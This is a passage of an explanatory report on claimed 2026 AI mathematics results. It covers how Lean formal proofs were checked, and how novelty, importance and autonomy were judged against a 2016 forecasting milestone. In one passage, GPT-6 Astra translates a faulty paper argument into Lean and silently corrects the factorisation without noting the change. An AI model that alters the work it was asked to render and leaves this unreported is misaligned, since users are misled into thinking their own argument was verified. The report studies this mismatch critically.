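*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports a formal statement of this hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The statement also excludes the number 1, where the zeta function is undefined. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean's version has an artificial value at 1, which the exclusion keeps out of the statement.

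On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Before anyone had finished checking the code, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that it was correct at 98% to 99%. He added that the check had to confirm that the code proved the intended hypothesis, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

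The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof" in a joint declaration, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes in detail. Together they covered the main ways a formal proof can mislead.

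| What might have been wrong | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's existing version of the hypothesis |
| Mathlib's version has a mistake | Mathematicians had written it before the proof existed; Sutherland also tested whether the result yields equivalent statements |
| The proof assumes something extra | It depends only on the three standard axioms |
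| Lean's kernel has a bug | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |
| The files contain code that tricks Lean | The checkers ran on an exported copy that can't execute anything |
| The proof works only on its author's computer | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |

One of the checkers, nanoda, took about 28 minutes to check the proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Formal proofs also show that con-leche cannot accept an incorrect proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the result could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This overlooks a possible mistake in the definitions, but those are short and people had been using them for over a year. It is hard to think of a conventional paper of any length that has survived comparable checks.

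### Papers and their formal versions

AI companies often publish a paper along with a Lean proof, but the code may confirm only the final theorem, not the rest of the paper.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that the speed grows without limit in a finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with the code. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. An estimate concerning pressure also has a different bound and a different method of proof in the code.

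They also give a simpler example, in which someone tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 by factorising it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the argument into Lean, its translation used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), with no note of the change. The proof passed, which shows that the theorem is true but not that the argument on paper is correct.

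These mismatches do not undermine the Navier-Stokes theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

Bastounis and colleagues argue more generally that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Their result is about all possible texts, so people can still compare one short statement with its formal version, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. The result gives more reason to doubt that any program can be relied on to translate a whole paper faithfully.

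The smooth Poincaré conjecture is another case in which the code and the main paper take different routes. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space with the basic shape of the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can be smoothly transformed into that sphere. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. It released a Lean proof and six papers, which construct *exotic spheres* that can be transformed into the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The main paper tells the spaces apart with Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The Lean proof instead counts solutions to equations from gauge theory, a branch of geometry, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*.

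The formal proof covers the core result, that the conjecture is false, but not other claims in the papers, such as the claim that infinitely many different exotic spheres exist. Experts have to check those by reading about 465 pages. According to IT之家, OpenAI said it had not run Lean or Comparator, a program that checks whether the code proves the stated theorem, when it added this material to its public collection, so other people need to run both. Paul Wedrich, a mathematician in Hamburg, said that Lean appeared to confirm one of the constructions but that mathematicians had only started on the details, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026).

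For a disproof, the danger is the reverse of the one in Erdős's problem: the formal statement might accidentally claim more than the conjecture does, which would make it easier to refute. For example, if the statement didn't fix the dimension at four, the exotic spheres that John Milnor found in seven dimensions in 1956 would already be a counterexample. To catch such an error, someone has to read the formal statement rather than the proof.

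The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture passed checks by both Lean and human readers. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced the proof in November 2026, and two independent implementations of Lean checked its four final theorems. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports two limits described in the accompanying notes: a human reader has to confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture, and one theorem relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalised.

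Before the announcement, the company showed the proof to four Stanford researchers who had solved a special case in August, and experts could then explain it to others. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote that he considered the proof correct although he did not fully understand it. This is reasonable when Lean has checked the steps and trusted colleagues understand the ideas.

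Anthropic used both methods for an earlier result about the zeta function. Two of its mathematicians studied Claude's argument while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. Doing both takes more work than either check alone, but they catch different problems. A reader may notice that the theorem is not the one people wanted, and Lean's kernel will reject a faulty step that a tired reader would miss late in a long proof.

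### Is a correct proof enough?

No human fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis yet. Alpöge has acknowledged that he has not mastered some of its methods, which come from outside his field. Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters.

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether anyone understands a proof. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of it would establish all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. Understanding the proof would not make them any more secure. David Turturean, who developed the system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, described it as a negative result that lets researchers stop pursuing one approach. They can stop as soon as they know the result is true. Mathematicians also constantly rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read.

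But those theorems normally have proofs that somebody understands. In a 1994 essay, William Thurston described mathematicians' job as finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. He had learned this from experience: early in his career he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, without explaining his ideas well enough, and other mathematicians left the subject. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts this and a recent warning from Timothy Gowers, who fears that the literature could expand enormously without any community of experts who understand it.

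Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between fields. A proof that nobody can follow gives them the answer without that insight. Maynard was "super excited" by the Claude-assisted proof but also found it "slightly unsatisfying", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, takes a similar view. Its statement of 4 December, reproduced in NewsNowGR's *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας*, explained that the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding.

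Mathematicians can also start from a formal proof and work towards understanding it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and get to work at once, asking questions until they understood the answers. Alpöge has said that the Riemann proof descends from an argument Stepanov used on a related problem, and he expects others to simplify the proof massively. His note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives specialists a place to begin.

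Litt is probably right about famous problems, because hundreds of people want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Gowers's worry is more convincing for the thousands of lesser theorems that AI systems could prove in a year, since few people will have a reason to study any one of them. Even a famous theorem may take a very long time to understand. Fifty years after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, mathematicians use it without hesitation, but many would still like a proof they could read.

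The 2016 milestone requires theorems that top journals would publish, and journals expect an argument that readers can follow, though they have sometimes accepted less. In 2005 the *Annals of Mathematics* published Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, although the referees could not check all of its computer calculations. But unlike 17 million lines of Lean, Hales's paper explained the strategy of the proof.

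## When does a proof count as new, important and the machine's own?

A correct proof may repeat an old one, settle a question that nobody cares about, or owe its main idea to a person. None of these would meet the 2016 theorem milestone, which requires a system to work autonomously and prove theorems publishable in a top journal. Judges therefore need to test for novelty, importance and autonomy as well as correctness. In 2026 AI systems passed all four tests on some famous problems. The evidence is weakest for the milestone's final requirement, that the system also come up with the theorems.

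### From contests to research

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, contestants have about an hour and a half for each of six problems. The organisers know the solutions, so they can mark an answer quickly. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. In early 2026, Daniel Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that practically every leading model could do as well.

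In research, unlike in a contest, nobody has checked that the problem has a solution or that a limited set of techniques is enough to find it. A mathematician may spend months trying to prove a statement that turns out to be false. Litt thought the open problems AI had solved by then were only about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad problem. If so, they had probably stayed open because few people had worked on them.

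FrontierMath, an Epoch AI benchmark, falls between contests and research. Mathematicians write new problems for it, some at research level, and already know the answers. The score measures how often a model gets the answer right, but not whether it could prove that answer, since a model may guess it from a pattern in small cases. Epoch AI also has a separate set of open problems. Solving any one of them is a new result, but a model can improve for a long time without solving any.

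Some mathematicians have also organised their own test, called First Proof. They take questions from their own research and hold back their proofs until the AI systems have answered. The Washington Post reported on its second round in 2026. The test is slow because the systems have to write full proofs, which experts must read. But it avoids two weaknesses of other tests, because a lucky guess gets no credit and there is no published solution for a model to find.

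In the same interview, Litt said that AI might resolve a "mildly interesting conjecture" within a year. Litt meant a conjecture that someone had stated in print and at least one person really cared about, preferably one that someone had spent a few hours thinking about. Within months, models were solving problems that whole fields had worked on for decades.

### Novelty

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, whose website lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

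Finding those papers was useful, because mathematicians often describe the same problem in different terms and a solution can go unnoticed for years. But GPT-5 had not proved anything new. The people at OpenAI had relied on a website's label to judge what mathematicians already knew. Terence Tao has since helped keep a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which separates solutions with no known precedent from those for which somebody later found an earlier proof.

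No search can prove that a result is new, since it may always have missed a paper. The risk of missing an earlier solution is greatest for obscure problems, because specialists would almost certainly have heard of a solution to a famous one.

The *unit distance problem*, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, was famous enough. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. If we put the points in a row with gaps of one unit, the answer is n − 1. A carefully scaled square grid does better, with about

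n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent gets ever closer to 1. Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

Understanding AI reports that the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called this "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, most specialists had believed the conjecture. They could hardly have kept believing it if someone had already published a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics and that people substantially improved the result within weeks. Aaronson (2026) mentions another counterexample, which mathematicians constructed mostly by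 themselves but which was directly inspired by the model's. All this is much better evidence of novelty than a literature search that finds no earlier counterexample.

Less famous problems don't have this protection. According to Aaronson, DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more Erdős problems at about the same time, with formal proofs in Lean. A formal proof shows that a solution is correct, but not whether it was copied.

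A theorem can also be new even if its proof relies on known ideas. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts. Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, it combined two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000. Many good papers by people also combine existing results, and Litt suggests that even a new technique may be a hundred known things put together in some way, so it would be unreasonable to require a machine to work from nothing.

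### Importance

Journals decide whether a result is important enough to publish, but a long paper can wait a year or more for a decision, so most of the AI proofs from 2026 do not have one yet. Until they do, we can ask what specialists think of a result and whether anyone had seriously tried to prove it before.

Both kinds of evidence are strong for VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 and Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November 2026. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table, or matrix. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, we find the permanent by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, in every possible way, and adding up the products. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products get a minus sign.

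A 13 × 13 matrix already has 13! products, which is more than six billion. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, so that a computer can find it in a number of steps that grows only like a fixed power of n, the number of rows. Nobody had found such a shortcut for the permanent, and VP ≠ VNP means that none exists if we may only add and multiply. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least

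2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c·(log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the number of steps eventually overtakes n³, n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. It grows very slowly, though. If c were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would reach 3 only for a matrix with about 134 million rows.

In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow called the result the field's most important of the year so far, and added that this meant a lot in 2026. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress "unprecedented", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Neither had a stake in the proof, and the question had been open for 47 years, so the result easily passes the test.

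The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that, unless P = NP, no fast method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. It was important because researchers had shown that, if true, it would settle how well computers can approximate many other problems. One example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more.

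In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a conjecture that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on for years. Moshkovitz said that the proof used a completely new construction, and had given a talk about it by the end of the month. Aaronson (2026) announced the talk in *Podcast about the Topic* with the word "Proved". Moshkovitz's opinion is particularly useful because someone who has tried many approaches to a problem can tell whether a solution contains something others missed.

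Experts are less reliable judges of results outside their own field. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, spent a couple of years as a student on *quantum parallel repetition*. The question is whether two cooperating players who share quantum particles become exponentially less likely to win every round of a difficult game as they play more rounds at once. OpenAI's model Astra proved in the summer of 2026 that they do. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote of feeling the importance of the new results "in my bones". But Yuen had never heard of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, until Claude found a counterexample to it that July.

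### Autonomy

People can contribute to a machine's proof by choosing the problem, steering the search, picking out the good attempts, or writing the paper. Mathematicians have no agreed scale for weighing these contributions. To disclose who did what after GPT-5 solved an open problem in algebraic geometry, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt published a paper that labels every paragraph as written by a human or by AI and links to the prompts and conversations.

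The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* objects that such labels take a lot of work and don't settle who deserves credit for writing the prompt or correcting the output. The labels also describe the wording rather than the ideas. A mathematician could write every sentence of a paper whose central idea came from a machine, or the other way round. The transcripts are more useful because they show when each idea first appeared.

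OpenAI's largest release involved little steering. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. According to Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, one unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was supposedly open. The model apparently got similar encouragement for the more than 3,600 problems it didn't solve, so the prompt didn't hint at which problems were within reach.

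Selecting the successful attempts can be a large contribution. If mathematicians had read thousands of wrong proofs to find a few hundred right ones, they would have done much of the difficult work. A proof checker such as Lean can do most of this selection without mathematical judgement, at least for proofs that have a formal version. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

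The choice of which results to announce also affects how impressive a release looks. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Those failures matter for judging how routinely the model succeeds, but they don't make the ten proofs any less autonomous.

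The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more of a collaboration. Levent Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. This suggests Alpöge contributed more at earlier stages. It is hard to say how much of the proof was the machine's own without seeing their conversations.

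Anthropic credited the proof of VP ≠ VNP to an internal Claude model. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, at the time of release, Anthropic's documentation stated that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Lean had confirmed it, but readers might still see the lack of human checking as a reason for doubt. It is also good evidence of autonomy, because people who have not checked an argument are unlikely to have supplied its details, though somebody could still have suggested the general approach.

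### Two results on all three tests

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. A typical condition is "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so a cleverer method could be faster than trying every combination, but its running time would still grow exponentially with n.

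On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about

2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n))

steps, where C is a constant, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The factor after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the hypothesis is false. The gain is purely theoretical. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the factor would be exactly 1 for 65,536 variables, which is no improvement on trying every choice. It would fall to a half only for about 10⁷⁷ variables.

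Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours later. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's model had reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

If "new" means published first, Anthropic's result narrowly fails the novelty test. But mathematicians normally credit people who make a discovery independently at the same time. The coincidence is more likely to mean that two similar models combined available ingredients in a similar way than that both found the argument in some forgotten paper. Nobody has produced such a paper, and Paturi told AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the result was a surprise.

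The result was clearly important. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers assumed the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Conclusions that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they need a different justification.

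Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. Litt had warned that after such simplifications, people may decide the problem was never very hard and so keep raising the standard for machines. The years before the proof are a better guide to the problem's difficulty. The MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams had long publicly doubted the hypothesis, yet neither he nor anyone else had refuted it in 27 years.

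The **invariant subspace problem** is about *operators*, which turn each vector in a space into another vector while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For instance, when an operator only stretches or shrinks a certain vector, the line through that vector is invariant. If we allow complex numbers, every operator on a space with finitely many dimensions (at least two) has such a line. *Hilbert spaces*, which physicists use in quantum mechanics, can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

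On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, which proves that the answer is no. It constructs an operator that can be applied repeatedly to any nonzero vector to produce results that we can combine to get as close as we like to any point in the space. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method. Claude started with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that turn every vector into zero after enough repetitions. It joined these spaces into larger and larger ones, adding small disturbances, and took the limit. Every finite stage has invariant subspaces, so the difficulty was ensuring that none survived in the limit.

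Others had tried to solve the problem. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* reports that Per Enflo, who had already solved it for a wider class of spaces, posted a 13-page paper about Hilbert spaces in 2023. Enflo argued that the answer was yes, but Claude's operator shows that this is wrong. A Jordanian team published a three-page solution in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Sky News Arabia's *فريق بحثي أردني يحل لغز رياضي عالق منذ عام 1949*, but mathematicians still treated the problem as open. Publication in a journal is therefore not enough to show that a problem has been solved.

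Claude's name on the paper is weak evidence of autonomy, because Anthropic decided whose name to put there. How the work was divided is better evidence. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

| Test | Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Claude's invariant subspace paper |
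|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Passed as an independent discovery; OpenAI published a few hours earlier | Passed; a leading expert had argued for the opposite answer |
| Importance | Passed; hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis | Passed; experts had worked on the problem for more than half a century |
| Autonomy: finding the proof | Passed for the core algorithm | Passed |
| Autonomy: posing the question | Not passed; the hypothesis dates from 1999 | Not passed; the question dates from the mid-20th century |

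### The theorem milestone in late 2026

The milestone requires a system to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove".

In its October release, OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. Mathematicians also fail at most of the famous problems they attempt, so it is more sensible to judge "routinely" by how often a system produces good theorems than by its success rate. According to Zvi, the October solutions covered 90 problems from one ranking of the 500 most important in mathematics. For comparison, the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, publishes only a few dozen papers a year. More major results followed in late October, November and December, in fields from number theory to topology. AI systems have therefore met the "routinely" condition.

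AI systems have also proved theorems without human help, except in choosing the problem. The best evidence is the October release, which used a single prompt and so left little room for human steering. A system can meet this condition even if other results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, involved more human help.

Whether the results are publishable depends on whether we judge the theorem or the paper. Some AI results were already on a par with discoveries in professional journals by April 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The October release included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said it would have won a human an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Top journals would surely want theorems like that.

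They might not want the papers as written. In August, Alpöge announced that the *six-sphere*, the six-dimensional counterpart of an ordinary sphere's surface, has a complex structure, which roughly means that mathematicians can do calculus on it with complex numbers. Many had tried and failed to settle this. Quanta Magazine reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, called the nearly 100-page paper, which Alpöge had written with Claude, "so poorly written". Three experts spent ten days making OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis more readable before the company released it. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, people have shortened the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 300,000. The milestone is about proving theorems rather than writing them up, so these faults probably don't count against it, but a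 strict judge could disagree.

The clause about generating the theorems is harder to judge. On a loose reading, a system only has to choose what to prove, so it could pick a well-known conjecture. A lab could probably get it to do that by adding one sentence to the prompt. The system would have to state a theorem nobody has stated before if the clause is read strictly.

Some of the 2026 results come close to the strict reading, because the original question did not state the theorem to be proved. For decades, researchers had tried to find the smallest exponent ω for which a computer can multiply two n × n matrices in about n^ω steps. In August 2026 the best known upper bound was 2.37117. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that no smaller exponent is possible. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. Bill Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's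 *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that someone might prove 2.25 optimal. People had asked for the value of ω, but the statement that it equals 2.25 seems to have come from the machine.

Claude's result about the zeros of the zeta function is another partial example. According to Scientific American, Anthropic's staff wanted to see what Claude could do with the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a better bound on a related quantity. Choosing a smaller, answerable question is an important part of a mathematician's work.

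No machine posed an important new question in either case. Quanta Magazine reported in April that some programs formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with little human help, but it did not consider any single result up to then a world-beating breakthrough.

Such a question would also be hard to recognise soon after a machine posed it. We can tell that the invariant subspace problem was important partly because people had struggled with it for decades, and a new question has no such history. As Defector points out, mathematicians develop good conjectures while working on older ones, and rely on a kind of taste to see which are promising. Often only later work shows whether they were right, so if an AI posed an excellent question in 2026, mathematicians might not know it until the 2030s.

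Mathematicians disagree about whether machines will learn to do this. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, told Understanding AI that people would probably supply new theories and frameworks while AI dealt with technical details. Jacob Tsimerman, another of that year's medallists, doubted such limits because people had said that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research. Later events slightly favour Tsimerman. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a method that solves several problems looks more like a theory than a technical detail.

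By October 2026, AI had met Grace's first draft of the milestone, from March 2016, which had no clause about generating theorems. It had also met the final version on the loose reading, or could easily do so. On the strict reading, nobody has shown that a system routinely thinks up theorems that top journals would want. But the survey asked only whether the task was feasible. A lab could have a model propose thousands of statements, prove as many as possible and keep the most interesting, so the task is more likely than not feasible even on the strict reading. The averaged forecast from 2016 did not reach a 50% chance of feasibility until 2059.

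## Who decides that a milestone has been reached, and do the judges agree?

Nobody has the authority to declare an AI milestone met, so developers, outside experts, forecasters and panels give their own verdicts. They mostly agree on clear cases, and some of their disagreements disappear once they reread the wording. Lasting disagreements tend to involve loose wording or evidence that is limited or private. Judges also change their minds. One person who scored the 2016 forecasts in detail reversed two of 32 verdicts after readers objected.

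### What each judge can see

| Judge | What the judge can see | Interest in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Unreleased models and every test run, failures included | Gains customers and investors from an impressive claim |
| Outside experts | What the developer publishes, plus any tests they can run themselves | A reputation for good judgement; some also sell evaluations or have a public position to defend |
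| A forecasting site's question writer | Public evidence up to a closing date | Wants a verdict that few users will dispute |
| An appointed panel | Whatever the parties agree to show it | Depends on who appoints and pays the members |
| Survey participants who vote | What each of them happens to have read or tried | Little at stake, though some have earlier forecasts to defend |

An AI system's developer knows the most about it and has the strongest reason to say it has reached a milestone. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). AGI is a loose term for a machine that can match people across most kinds of mental work. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg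 Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, but Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether his statement was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), which gives nobody a way to check his claim.

Outside experts gave more precise answers, but to narrower questions. The non-profit ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's method for preserving its hidden reasoning between requests. With that method, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a major milestone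 but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rated Astra less favourably. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model. The two organisations tested different abilities, so their results don't contradict each other, but a reader could cite either result as the independent verdict on Astra.

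Live Science also reports that a draft announcement sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which became 99.9% at launch. Two Stanford researchers attributed such changes to rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. ARC Prize's results include both figures, 98.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. Both scores were therefore genuine, but the launch figure was the best of six settings. Choosing the best setting hardly matters here because all six scores are above 96%, but it would matter a great deal if the scores were near a threshold.

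On a forecasting site, someone writes the resolution criteria before the result is known, and the judge then applies them to public evidence. This makes it harder to skew the verdict afterwards, but it encourages judges to read the criteria literally even when that misses the point. The 2016 survey's organisers wrote the tasks and collected the forecasts but appointed no one to judge them.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

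In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, a researcher at a think tank judged which of the 32 tasks AI had achieved and how accurate the experts' forecasts had been. The researcher counted ten tasks as met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts had implied about nine.

To measure accuracy, the scorer used the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. If experts gave a task a 10% chance, it contributes one of these amounts to the average:

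- Task met: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81
- Task not met: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

Respondents had estimated when each task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The scorer took the median date for each probability and gave the task the highest probability whose date had passed. For StarCraft, the median dates were 2, 5 and 10 years after the survey. The scorer evaluated the forecasts at the five-and-a-half-year mark, so StarCraft counted as a 50% forecast.

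In the first version, the scorer counted the StarCraft milestone as met and judged that AI could not yet concisely explain how a machine plays any game that machines play well. With these verdicts, the experts' Brier score was 0.19. Readers objected, and in early March the scorer reversed both verdicts, which raised the score to 0.21.

For the StarCraft milestone, a reader pointed out that AlphaStar had not beaten the absolute champions, and the scorer decided that "the best human players" should mean the very best. For the milestone on explaining games, the same reader had played part of a chess game against ChatGPT, which explained all its moves before it began to make impossible ones. The scorer then played Scrabble with ChatGPT and asked it to imagine watching an Atari program play, and it clearly described what it imagined. This is weak evidence, because the task is to explain what a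 machine really did, in any such game.

The whole change in the Brier score came from the doubtful verdict on explaining games. The forecast for that task was 10%, so counting it as met added 0.80 to the total, or 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. The StarCraft verdict had no effect, because a 50% forecast contributes 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The table applies the same method to two other disputed tasks.

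| Verdicts | Tasks met | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First version: StarCraft met, explaining games not met | 10 | 0.19 |
| Revised version: StarCraft not met, explaining games met | 10 | 0.21 |
| Revised version, with translation also met | 11 | 0.24 |
| Revised version, with translation and a high-school essay also met | 12 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the experts score worse than someone who answered 50% every time, but only because the scorer rounded their forecasts down. If we draw straight lines between the experts' dates instead, the revised verdicts give a score of about 0.22. Counting translation and the essay as met raises it only to about 0.23.

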